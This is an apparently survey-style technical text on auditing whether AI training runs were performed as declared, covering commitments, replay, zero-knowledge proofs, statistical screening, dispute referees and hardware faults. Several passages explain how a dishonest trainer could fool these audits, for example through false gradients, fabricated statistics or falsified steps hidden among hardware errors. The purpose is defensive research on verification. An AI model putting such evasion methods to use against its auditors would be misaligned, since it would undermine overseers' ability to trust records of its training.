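A deep check could also be narrow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes starting from one output of a neural network and following a random path backward through one unit in each layer. At each unit, the auditor checks the activation against all of the unit's inputs. In the two-layer example, the path might run from the 2.5 on machine 2 to the 5 on machine 1 and then to the input (3, 1). This covers every layer with a small fraction of the computation needed to check thousands of entries in each. It can easily miss an error that affects only a few units, and so far it has been used for inference, not for the backward pass or the update.

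### Joining local checks into a chain

Within a training step, the output of one layer is the input of the next, so the two published roots must be equal:

root(output of layer ℓ) = root(input of layer ℓ + 1)

The auditor can compare roots without a proof. If the trainer publishes six 32-byte roots for each of 126 layers, the roots from 100,000 steps take up about 2.4 gigabytes, so the auditor could compare all of them. Lim and Yong avoid this comparison by having neighboring parts share one commitment to the boundary between them. But matching roots show only that both layers refer to the same values, which could still be wrong.

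The match has to be exact. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that errors within an allowed tolerance at each layer can add up to any change in the final output within a set range. For any network, a cheater can build another that normally gives the same results but lets such errors steer its output. Bit-exact training leaves no tolerance for a cheater to exploit.

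Each step starts from the committed weights that the previous update produced, so the steps form a chain from the starting weights to the final model.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives the argument for a complete chain of layers during inference. If the final output is wrong although every proof passes, there must be a first layer where the values depart from the true computation. Either that layer's proof is false, or two different sets of values share one commitment, and the cryptography makes both extremely unlikely. For 32 layers, Wang puts the total probability of such a failure at about 3 × 10<sup>−37</sup>. The argument requires a proof for every layer, because otherwise the first wrong layer could be one that nobody checked.

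Sampling can leave a false part unchecked. In Lim and Yong's test with Llama-2-70B, the system committed to the boundaries of all 163 parts of the computation. It always proved the first and last parts, to tie the computation to the user's prompt and the model's answer, and it proved three others chosen at random. If one of the remaining 161 parts was false, the chance of checking it was 3/161, or about 1.9%. Stronger proofs of the selected parts would not raise that chance, because they would not change which parts the system selects.

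The update between two steps is an especially tempting place to cheat. Suppose the trainer in the worked example wants to replace the weight 2 with 10, taken from another model. It can claim that the gradient was −64, since 2 − (−64)/8 = 10. The trainer would then pass a challenge to the update but fail a challenge to the gradient, because the correct gradient is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. However, random challenges will probably miss the swap if the trainer makes it at only one step.

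With Adam, the auditor could make such a swap much harder by checking a few weights at every step. Adam can move a weight by only a few times the learning rate in one step, whatever the gradient. Checking one weight's update takes a little arithmetic and seven Merkle paths, one for the gradient and six for the old and new values of the weight and its two running averages. This comes to about 12,000 constraints, using the paper's per-operation figures. Checking 100 random weights at each of 100,000 steps would then take about two minutes on 1,024 GPUs, not counting any fixed overhead for each proof. If at least 5% of the weights changed by more than Adam allows in any one step, the check would catch it with a probability above 99%. A cheater would have to spread the swap over many steps with false gradients, which would give random challenges to the backward pass more chances to find one.

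The obstacle is storage rather than proving time, because the trainer needs the old values at every step. With 100-step audit windows, keeping the gradients would add about 81 terabytes to the 405 terabytes of full snapshots.

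## Ways to check the answer to a challenge

The challenges described so far end with a zero-knowledge proof. An auditor could instead screen the trainer's record for statistical signs of cheating, replay part of the run, or ask a referee to settle a disagreement between two parties that both did the training. These methods already work on small models, but nobody has built the proof of a full training step that the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs. The choice of method depends largely on whom the auditor trusts and how many of the trainer's secrets it may see.

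### Screening the record statistically

Just after training on a text, a language model predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it hasn't seen. In 2023 Choi and colleagues used this effect to test whether each checkpoint came from the data that the trainer declared. They define the memorization of a text d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts at W) − (loss on d at W)

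where the held-out texts are ones that the trainer kept out of training. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. For the data between two checkpoints, average memorization was highest at the checkpoint that came immediately afterward, and then it gradually faded.

Invented checkpoints don't show this peak. In one test, the team trained honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, then made up the later ones by blending the fifth with a final model in changing proportions. Checking 1% of the data was enough to expose the invented checkpoints. Testing a whole run at this rate takes about 1.3% as much computation as training, if running the model on a text takes a third as much as training on it.

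The test can also put an upper limit on the share of the declared data that the trainer skipped. The auditor measures how much the model's memorization of each held-out text changed between two checkpoints, and finds the value that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall below the same value. If 4% of the declared texts fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 0.04/0.10 = 40% of them.

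The memorization test doesn't detect undeclared extra data, because an auditor can't measure the memorization of text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of extra data from GitHub between two checkpoints, the test showed no difference, but replaying that part of the run did. This seriously limits the test's use in enforcing a rule against training on certain data. The auditor also needs the declared data, the weights and the training code, so the trainer has to reveal nearly all its secrets.

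SciCheck, a system by Nguyen and colleagues, combines statistics with replay. Researchers post a blueprint before each run they want verified. For every batch, the trainer reports summary numbers such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The auditor does its own full training run under the same blueprint and trains a neural network to recognize normal numbers. The auditor also replays ten short segments of the trainer's run.

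One of the reported statistics measures how consistently the entries of the gradient point in one direction:

η = (mean of the entries)² / (mean of the squared entries)

If a cheater flips the sign of a random fraction s of the entries, their squares don't change, but their mean shrinks on average to 1 − 2s times its old value, so η falls to about (1 − 2s)² times its old value. Flipping 30% of the signs leaves about 16% of the original η, well below the auditor's limit, which is 40% of the η in the auditor's own run. Flipping 10% leaves about 64%, and this check missed every such run for two of the three types of model tested.

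Nguyen and colleagues evaluated SciCheck on 2,700 training runs. The models had 100,000 to 500,000 weights and were of three types: a classifier for particle-physics data, an image classifier, and an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. In the 1,620 runs that were not controls, SciCheck's F1 score was 0.966 for the particle-physics classifier, 0.906 for the image classifier and 0.976 for the autoencoder. F1 reaches 1 if a system rejects every dishonest run and no honest ones. SciCheck rejected 4.4% of the honest runs for the image classifier and none for the other two.

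The combined system's performance came mostly from replay. Replay alone matched the combined system for two types of model and scored slightly higher, at 0.922, for the image classifier. The statistics alone scored 0.28 to 0.41 at the same settings and 0.43 to 0.61 after tuning. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

The three statistical detectors could not reliably identify fabricated runs, in which the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of its record with genuine statistics from its last pass through the data, plus a little noise. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the detectors rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A cheater could also copy all its statistics from a separate honest run.

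Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because of the auditor's own run. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. For a large run, then, SciCheck's statistical layer would take more work than repeating the training.

### Replaying part of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced replay as a way to show who had trained a model. Their procedure is as follows:

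1. During training, the trainer saves the weights every k steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and hashes of those examples.
2. It encrypts this log so that only the auditor can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The auditor tests whether the starting weights look random.
4. For each pass through the data, the auditor compares the saved checkpoints to see where the weights moved furthest. It replays those stretches.
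5. It accepts a stretch if the replayed weights end within a set distance of the trainer's.

Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes because honest training usually moves the weights a little at a time, while a forger who jumps from one model to another produces a large change. But a cheater can predict which stretches of training the auditor will pick, and other researchers later found ways to forge a passing log with little computation. Revealing the audit seed only after the trainer has committed to its record keeps the trainer from predicting the auditor's choices.

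The trainer can keep its data private until the auditor asks for a particular stretch, but auditing a long run can still reveal much of the dataset. If the auditor replays 5% of each pass and the trainer makes ten passes through the data, the auditor can expect to see about 40% of the dataset (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>), compared with 5% for a single pass.

Replay is weaker when it has to tolerate rounding differences. SciCheck calculates its error as

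e = (distance from the replayed final weights to the claimed ones) / (distance the weights moved in the replay)

If a trainer skips a segment and submits the same weights for its start and end, the error e is 1. For the image classifier, whose GPU results varied from run to run, the accepted error was as high as 0.84 in some tests. One fabricated run passed even though the auditor replayed the segment in which training had stopped. The trainer had done 35 of the segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58. That was within the limit of 0.65, but a bit-exact replay would have caught the missing steps.

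The replayed segments also have to come from the run that produced the submitted model. As described, SciCheck doesn't check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, so a trainer could commit to an honest run and submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing the committed hashes would fix this.

An exact replay checks every number in a training step, so it detects even one altered weight, which a proof that samples a few thousand entries of each matrix would almost certainly miss. Replay is also much faster. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs could repeat a Llama 3.1 405B step with 15.6 million tokens in about a minute and a half, not counting the time to load the checkpoint. A sampled zero-knowledge proof of the same step was estimated to take nine weeks on the same number of GPUs.

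Replaying a step puts the trainer's secrets at risk, because whoever does it needs the weights, the batch and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the replay on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The auditor would receive only hashes, and the trainer would bring the matching data and weights into the sealed facility. Cankaya's proposal, described earlier, is a more detailed design for such a facility. The facility would have to hold terabytes of the trainer's most valuable data, and a single leak could do the trainer more harm than the audit is worth. To replay a step exactly, the facility would also need the right type of chip and would have to do the additions in their original order.

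Choi and colleagues also suggest that an auditor without enough hardware to replay a chosen segment could ask the trainer to retrain it on the trainer's own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together. The auditor then picks a shorter segment between these checkpoints, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the auditor to replay.

### Settling a dispute between two re-runs

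Verde, the system by Arun and colleagues, is for a customer who pays several companies to do the same training job. If all the results match, the customer accepts them. If they differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

Suppose companies A and B each train a model for 1,024 steps, save a checkpoint every 32 steps, and report different final weights. The dispute might proceed like this:

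1. Each company sends the referee the hashes of its 32 checkpoints. The hashes match up to step 640 and differ at step 672.
2. Both companies go back to step 640, rerun the next 32 steps and hash the result after each one. The hashes match after step 655 and differ after step 656.
3. Both rerun step 656 and send a hash for every operation in it. The first difference is at a matrix product in the seventh layer.
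4. The companies agree on the inputs to this product but not on the output. The referee asks for the inputs, does the multiplication and sees whose output is correct.

Each company has rerun 33 steps, about 3% of the job. The referee could also have found step 656 by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes ten rounds because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Arun and colleagues prefer to compare many hashes in each round, since hashes are short and this needs fewer rounds.

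The companies might instead disagree about what the operation was or what went into it. If they disagree about the operation, the referee can compare it with the customer's description of the model. If the disputed input is a weight from the start of the step, only the company with the correct weight can produce a Merkle path to the checkpoint both have already accepted. Each checkpoint hash is the Merkle root of all the operations in the preceding step, so a company can't give one record of the operations while the referee is looking for the disputed step and a different one while it is looking for the disputed operation.

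One honest company is enough to guarantee the right result. If anyone disagrees with it, there must be a first operation where the two had the same inputs but got different outputs. The training is exactly repeatable, so only one output can be correct, and the honest company has it. The honest company will therefore win this comparison against any number of cheaters, whereas a majority vote would fail if most of the companies cheated in the same way.

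The guarantee fails if every company is dishonest. If they all report the same false result, there is no dispute. If they report different false results, the referee accepts one of them. The customer therefore has to choose companies that are unlikely to collude or to share a faulty data center.

Verde at least doubles the compute needed for training, even before the slowdown from RepOps, and the two companies and the referee all have access to the model and the data. Verde is therefore unsuitable for auditing a complete frontier run, but its search could be useful if an auditor's replay of one step disagreed with the trainer's record. A neutral third party could trace the disagreement to a single operation and recompute only that operation. This would give an honest trainer some protection against a mistaken or dishonest auditor.

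### Why a zero-knowledge proof costs so much

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the trainer's data secret without a sealed facility or a trusted referee, but producing one takes far more computation than the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote a 2025 estimate by Baker and others that it would take about 500,000 times as much. At that rate, proving a 67-day run would take about 90,000 years on the same machines.

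*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proofs take so much computation and memory. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime, and some of these numbers are 256 bits long, whereas AI chips are designed for numbers of 8 or 16 bits. A proof also has to cover every intermediate value in the computation, not just the result. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for one step on one example produces so many of these values that the proof system allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, though not all at once. The system must then commit to the values and later prove facts about them.

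The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduces the work in three ways. First, the trainer supplies the values, so the checking program only has to check them. The program's purpose-built checks use about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Without these checks, the program would have to imitate the GPU's arithmetic in software, which would take about 1,000 processor cycles for each multiplication and addition.

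Second, the program checks only a sample of the results. A matrix product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has about 34 million entries, so checking 4,605 of them reduces the work by a factor of about 7,300. Together with the purpose-built checks, sampling reduces the work of the proof by a factor of roughly 80,000, close to the "five orders of magnitude" given in the paper.

Third, the auditor challenges only a few parts of the run. A proof that takes nine weeks for a step that takes a minute and a half is still about 60,000 times slower than training, so proving every step would be infeasible even if each proof covered only a sample of the entries in each matrix.

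#### Freivalds' shortcut

For exact numbers, there is a much better way to check a matrix product than sampling it. To test whether C = AB, Freivalds' algorithm picks a random column of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For example, let

- A = [1 2; 3 4]
- B = [5 6; 7 8]
- C = [19 22; 43 50]
- r = (1, 2)

where a semicolon starts a new row. Then Br = (17, 23), and both A(Br) and Cr are (63, 143). If the trainer had changed the 50 in C to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the test would fail.

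The shortcut is fast because it only multiplies matrices by a single column. For a product of a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix and a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, it needs about 1,600 times fewer multiplications than recalculating the product. It also covers every entry of the product. With numbers modulo a prime of about two billion, the size used in this design, a false product would pass with a probability of at most one in two billion.

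Rounding can make this test reject an honest calculation, because adding before multiplying leads to different rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every result to a whole number, A is the single number 0.4, and B is the row (4, 4). Each product is 1.6, so the correct rounded C is (2, 2). With r = (1, 1), Cr is 4. But Br is 8, so A(Br) is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which rounds to 3. Since 3 and 4 don't match, the test rejects C even though it is correct.

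An auditor could scale all the values up to exact whole numbers. These would be too large for the proof system's usual arithmetic, and splitting them into pieces would require about 121 times as much computation per operation. The exact product would still differ from the GPU's rounded one, so the proof would also have to check the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see more promise in recent work on proofs that tolerate small errors. They estimate that a working shortcut could reduce the main computational burden by a factor of 10 to 100, but it would have to reliably distinguish rounding from cheating.

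#### About 90 constraints for each multiply-add

Until someone finds such a shortcut, the program has to check each sampled entry one multiplication and addition at a time. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits, and the proof treats each of these as a whole number. To check one multiply-add, it must:

- multiply the digits and add the exponents
- shift the result to line up with the running total
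- add the two
- confirm that the total was rounded correctly

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the multiplication to take 30–50 constraints and the addition and rounding to take 40–60. They estimate a total of 90, with a range of 50 to 150. These checks make up about 99% of the proof, so the time it takes depends almost directly on the total. They hope that better encoding could reduce the total to 30–50.

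### Proofs of training in late 2026

Existing systems can already prove a backward pass, but only for small models or for a limited kind of fine-tuning.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | A full training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| zkLoRA, later renamed VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step on one example | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments |
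| VFT | A fine-tuning step with 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 17–31 seconds on 2–4 GPUs |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds |

The figures for Kaizen, which proved the training of an image model, come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, quoted earlier, said that nobody has proved the backward pass for a model of even a million weights. The Kaizen figures contradict that statement, but their narrower claim, about full language models in native floating-point arithmetic, still holds.

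*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the forward pass, backward pass and update were computed correctly for low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to them. The proof therefore doesn't need the gradients for the large original matrices, which are the part of a step that takes the most work to check in ordinary training with large batches.

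Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, reran it on a single A100 GPU. With 2,048 tokens, a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the fine-tuning step. A 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds. Verifying these proofs took 40–47 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds in the original tests. At 253 seconds per example, proving a modest job of 1,000 steps with 64 examples each would take one GPU about six months.

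Despite its name, zkLLMPoT ("zero-knowledge proof of training") proves only a finished model's score, not that any training took place. Liang and colleagues calculated the total times by adding up measurements of the main operations, run on synthetic data.

zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT work with fixed-point copies of the model, as do the other provers that Xia and colleagues measured. A proof about a fixed-point copy can't answer a challenge in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The copy's results differ slightly from the ones the GPUs calculated, so they wouldn't match the hashes that the trainer published during the run.

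The biggest technical risk for that design is therefore a complete backward pass in native arithmetic. It uses mostly the same parts as the forward pass (multiply-adds, table lookups and Merkle paths), but nobody has combined them for a language model and shown that the gradients match a GPU's bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to try this first on a model with a million weights. They call this the highest-risk milestone on their roadmap and write that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Kaizen and zkLoRA are good evidence that the logic of backpropagation is not such an obstacle, but much weaker evidence that a proof can handle the GPUs' rounding with a reasonable amount of computation.

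Developers could also change the training to suit the proof. If a developer trained its model with whole numbers, the proof could cover the actual computation without imitating floating-point rounding. Xia and colleagues list this as an open problem. Small language models give nearly the same output after conversion to 12-bit whole numbers, but it is unclear whether whole numbers are accurate enough for training. Developers would also have to agree to train their most expensive models differently just to make them easier to audit.

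### Secure hardware and the choice of method

A fifth option is attested secure hardware. The chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of which program it ran, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and also hides the data from the auditor. Xia and colleagues combine it with sampling. Their system commits to intermediate results while fine-tuning a model and later reruns random parts of the computation inside secure hardware. Making the commitments slowed training by 11–36%.

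However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rival states, because only a few companies make such chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and installing chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

Exact replay in a sealed facility looks like the most practical near-term choice for a frontier run. It doesn't need a breakthrough in cryptography, and it checks a whole step instead of a sample. A trainer that refuses to let its weights leave its own machines would find a zero-knowledge proof more attractive, if someone can build one. Statistical tests might help an auditor decide where to look, but they are too easy to fool to support a verdict on their own.

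| Method | Whom or what the auditor must trust | What the auditor sees | Largest tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization test | The declared list of data | Data, weights and code | Language models with up to 1 billion weights |
| SciCheck's statistics | The trainer's reported numbers | Summary numbers and the blueprint | Models with up to 500,000 weights |
| Replay by the auditor | Its own hardware and software | Everything in the replayed steps | Small models and fine-tuning jobs |
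| Replay in a sealed facility | The facility's computers and isolation | Hashes and the result | None; proposals only |
| Dispute between two re-runs | At least one of the parties that did the training | The model and the data | Reproducible fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and a public checking program | Commitments and the result | Fixed-point LoRA steps for models with up to 13 billion weights |
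| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer | The program's signature and the result | Sampled fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model |

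## False alarms and false records

An honest trainer can fail a challenge because chips sometimes calculate a wrong result without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory protects stored data, but it can't catch mistakes in the calculation itself (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*).

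The usual cause of silent data corruption in large training runs is a chip defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), which covers four generations of computing hardware at Google, estimates that about 1 in 1,000 chips have such defects, regardless of chip type. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would contain about 16 defective ones.

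These chips are hard to detect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Tests before the GPUs entered service found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared around a year later. Some GPUs failed only with particular operations and input values, and standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked normal.

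### How one wrong bit spoils a record

The 16-bit format used in training stores the number 5 as 0100000010100000. If a fault flips the last bit, the 5 becomes 5.03125. If it flips the third bit, the 5 becomes about 9.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Small errors usually have little effect on training. When Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training a small language model, only flips in some of the bits that set a number's order of magnitude measurably changed the loss.

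But even a harmless error changes the Merkle root. Suppose that in the earlier four-item tree, a fault altered d<sub>1</sub> before the trainer hashed it. If the auditor later challenges d<sub>3</sub>, the trainer recomputes the data on healthy chips and gets the correct d<sub>1</sub>. This changes h<sub>1</sub> and therefore the hash a, which is one of the two hashes the trainer must hand over with d<sub>3</sub>. The hashes no longer produce the published root, so the trainer can't open d<sub>3</sub>, even though d<sub>3</sub> was never wrong. Keeping the original tensors would solve this, but with a realistic batch they fill hundreds of terabytes at every step.

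The error can also affect later steps, because a wrong gradient changes the weights they build on. If the trainer saved the changed weights, it can still prove the next step. If it has to replay from an earlier checkpoint, the fault probably won't happen again, so every step from the fault to the next checkpoint will differ from the record.

### How often honest trainers would fail

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume one corruption per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 to 1,000 in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. If 1,000 corruptions fall in different steps of a 100,000-step run, 1% of the steps are wrong. An audit that replays 1,000 full steps would then include at least one wrong step with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 99.996%, so a rule that rejects on any mismatch would reject almost every honest trainer. The paper's proof that honest trainers pass doesn't cover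 this case, because it applies only if every step is bit-exact.

Altenbernd and colleagues cite a much lower rate from Meta, which reported six incidents in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The higher estimate is based on two older papers, and one of them, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), describes a defective CPU rather than a GPU.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google language models, the company repeated about 0.25% of training steps because something looked suspicious, and 6% of these repeats revealed real corruption. That is 0.015% of all steps, or 15 in 100,000. The figures from Meta and Google are lower bounds, because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

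Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat the audited steps as independent draws. Su and colleagues give the exact formula for drawing without repeats. If R of K steps are wrong and the auditor checks q, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − C(K − R, q) / C(K, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. For K = 100,000 this gives:

| Wrong steps | Basis | Audit of 500 steps | Audit of 1,000 steps |
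|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Google's confirmed cases | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | Low end of the assumed range | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 | High end of the assumed range | 99.3% | 99.996% |

The table assumes that the trainer saved its full state before every step. If it saved a checkpoint only every 20 steps, each fault would spoil 10.5 steps on average. Even Google's 15 cases would then spoil about 158 steps, and an honest trainer would have about a 55% chance of failing an audit of 500 steps.

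Faults also cluster, because a defective chip can err repeatedly. In a 67-day run, one GPU that corrupts 1% of the steps during a single week spoils about 100 steps. Finding bad chips quickly is therefore very important, and Zheng and colleagues report that a chip's error rate typically rises once it starts to fail.

### Catching errors before they enter the record

If the trainer notices an error before it commits to a step, it can repeat the step and commit to the correct result. Google does something similar for its own purposes. It immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares checksums from each chip, which usually identifies a faulty chip within minutes.

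Zheng and colleagues describe a ByteDance system that splits the cluster into two halves when something looks wrong and gives both the same data. If their hashes differ, a third group of machines breaks the tie. The system adds less than 4% overhead, and training resumes within an hour. It had handled 40 incidents by publication. The system depends on deterministic training, which ByteDance found changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. This is encouragingly small compared with the 1.6–8.2% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured, although the two teams used different software and models.

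Both companies start from a visible symptom, such as a jump in the loss. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that repeats a training step when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly. It slowed training by about 1% and removed the damage from the faults they injected. But it is designed to ignore harmless errors, which change a hash just as harmful ones do. Running every step twice on different chips would catch nearly all errors, but it would double the computation needed for training.

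The trainer should record every repeat in the hash chain when it happens, before anyone knows the audit seed. This takes little effort, and the records also account for extra network traffic that an auditor might otherwise mistake for undeclared training. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or returns to an earlier checkpoint. Because training is exactly repeatable, a trainer can't get a different result by repeating a step. But a trainer that returns to a checkpoint and changes the data or settings needs to make a new commitment.

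### When the audit finds a mismatch

The auditor will discover some errors only after the run. It can then have the step in question repeated on other hardware, which takes about a minute and a half on 1,024 GPUs for a Llama-sized step. If the new result matches the record, the error was in the audit. If several healthy machines agree with each other but not with the record, the record is wrong, though this doesn't show whether a fault or cheating caused the error.

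Testing the original chip sometimes reproduces the fault. In one case at ByteDance, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked in six of them. Other chips fail far less often. The rarest fault that Zheng and colleagues confirmed appeared in 0.000001% of replays, so reproducing it would take about 100 million attempts on average. Because a faulty chip can pass a test, an auditor can't treat a clean result as evidence of cheating.

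The simplest rule is to allow some errors, but a cheater can then hide falsified steps among them. If faults affect 1% of steps, an audit of 1,000 steps finds 10 on average, and the auditor must tolerate up to 18 so that honest trainers pass 99% of the time. A cheater that falsifies another 500 steps, or 0.5% of the run, raises the average to 15 and still passes about 82% of the time. If there were no faults and the auditor tolerated no errors, the cheater would pass less than 1% of the time. At Google's confirmed fault rate, the auditor needs to tolerate only one error, and the same cheater would pass about 3.5% of the time.

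A worse flaw of counting errors is that it would let a trainer swap in another model's weights at one step. The swap creates only one mismatch, so the auditor would excuse it under the allowance even after checking that step.

The cause of a mismatch therefore matters more than how often mismatches occur. The auditor can escalate to a deeper challenge and look for the first operation where the record and the replay differ, much as Verde's referee does. A hardware fault should start on one chip, and everything after it should follow correctly from the wrong value. This check is slow if it requires zero-knowledge proofs, since even a chain of six layers might take three days with a realistic batch. A proof also can't cover the faulty operation itself, because its result is wrong. To prove the operations that followed, the trainer needs the original wrong value, which it probably has only if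 it noticed the error at the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing hardware faults from cheating as an open problem. They suggest statistical tests that look for random, memoryless errors or known kinds of hardware failure. ByteDance found that the same chip errs repeatedly on the same kind of work, which is evidence against treating faults as memoryless. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) offers a better basis for such tests. It uses three million hours of simulation to describe which bits flip together in a data-center GPU and how errors group among neighboring threads, though a cheater can study and imitate the same patterns.

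A sensible rule might excuse errors that the trainer corrected and logged before the seed was revealed. For any other mismatch, the trainer would have to trace the error to one chip and hand that chip over for testing. It would also have to show that no weight moved further than the optimizer allows in one step, which would rule out a sudden swap. Nobody has tested such a rule, and some honest trainers with rare faults would still fail it.

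### Bugs, lost data and late proofs

Software bugs are easier to recognize than hardware faults because they usually repeat. If the tool that translates the training code into the specification gets an operation wrong, every healthy machine will show the same mismatch wherever that operation occurs. The initial proof should expose most such bugs before the run, but it can miss bugs in code that is used only later.

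The trainer can't fix this by editing the old specification, because it could then change the description to match whatever it had done. The first claim would still have failed, but the trainer could publish a corrected specification as a new claim and have the whole run audited again with a new secret seed.

Lost data and late proofs also count as failures, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count it as a failure if a trainer withdraws after the seed is open. The auditor may not draw a replacement or shrink the sample, because even a few replacements would greatly help a cheater. Suppose a cheater has falsified 1% of the steps and the auditor checks 500. If no replacements are allowed, the cheater passes about 0.7% of the time. If it may replace up to five steps, and the replacements are honest, it passes about 62% of the time, and with unlimited replacements it always passes.

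Honest trainers can protect themselves against lost data fairly cheaply by keeping a second, independent copy. If each copy loses 0.1% of steps, the second copy cuts the chance of failing an audit of 500 steps from about 39% to about 0.05%. The deadline should also leave enough time for the proof system to start again if it crashes.

Failing in these ways doesn't prove that a trainer cheated. A regulator could record the run as unverified, demand a closer audit of the next one, and reserve heavier penalties for evidence of deliberate falsification. But an unverified run must not receive the benefits of a verified one, or a trainer who cheated could lose the data and face little penalty.

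### Records of training that never took place

Early proof-of-learning tests could accept records of training that never took place. Three of the assumptions behind these tests are now known to be unsafe, and later designs replace all three.

| Assumption that failed | Present safeguard | What the safeguard depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A replay that ends close to the claimed weights is good enough | Bit-exact replay, or limits measured on honest runs | A way to handle hardware faults, or honest measurement |
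| The auditor can choose what to check by a predictable rule | A random choice from a seed that stays secret until the record is frozen | Enough challenges to hit the false steps |
| The trainer can write up its record after training | Commitments before the run and after every step | An auditor that receives each commitment on time |

Choi and colleagues note that the distance allowed between a replayed result and the trainer's record trades false alarms against missed cheating. A checker that widens it to avoid flagging honest trainers also makes it easier for false records to pass. Bit-exact replay removes this tolerance, but a harmless flipped bit then causes a mismatch. If the auditor makes a generous allowance for hardware faults, it becomes somewhat easier again for false records to pass.

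Secret selection also requires evidence that survives until the audit, so Su and colleagues make the trainer responsible for keeping it available.

Choi and colleagues guard against records written afterward by having the starting weights and data order fixed in advance. They report that their defenses cover all published attacks on proof-of-learning that work at scale, but describe their methods as heuristics without a proof of security. The hash chain goes further by fixing the result of every step as the run proceeds. If the auditor notes when each link arrives, a trainer can't pass off records made in one evening as two months of training.

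The early scheme was also designed to stop a weaker opponent, someone who wanted to claim a model for less than the cost of training it, whereas Choi and colleagues want to stop any forgery that is computationally feasible. A government could spend as much on a false record as on a real run and still publish its commitments on schedule. Random challenges should expose such a record if enough of its steps are false, but only the network tap or an inspection of the chips could reveal genuine training done on other machines.

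## Choosing how many challenges to make and how deep

An auditor can check only a small part of a large run, so it has to decide how many challenges to make and how much computation each should cover. The choice depends mainly on how rare a deviation the auditor wants to catch.

### The sampling rule

Suppose a fraction f of the items in a record is false and the auditor draws k items at random. Each draw lands on a correct item with probability 1 − f. The chance that all of them do, so that the audit finds nothing, is

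miss probability = (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

To keep the miss probability down to m, the auditor needs

k = ln(1/m) / −ln(1 − f) ≈ ln(1/m) / f

draws, where the approximation holds for small f. Catching deviations that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many draws. Extra certainty requires far fewer, since lowering the miss probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles k. The size of the record hardly matters. If 1% of the items are false, 459 draws find at least one with 99% probability, whether there are a hundred thousand items or a billion.

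| Fraction that is false | Draws for a 5% miss probability | For 1% | For 10<sup>−20</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 437 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 46,052 |

The last column comes from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who recommend checking 4,605 entries in each challenged tensor.

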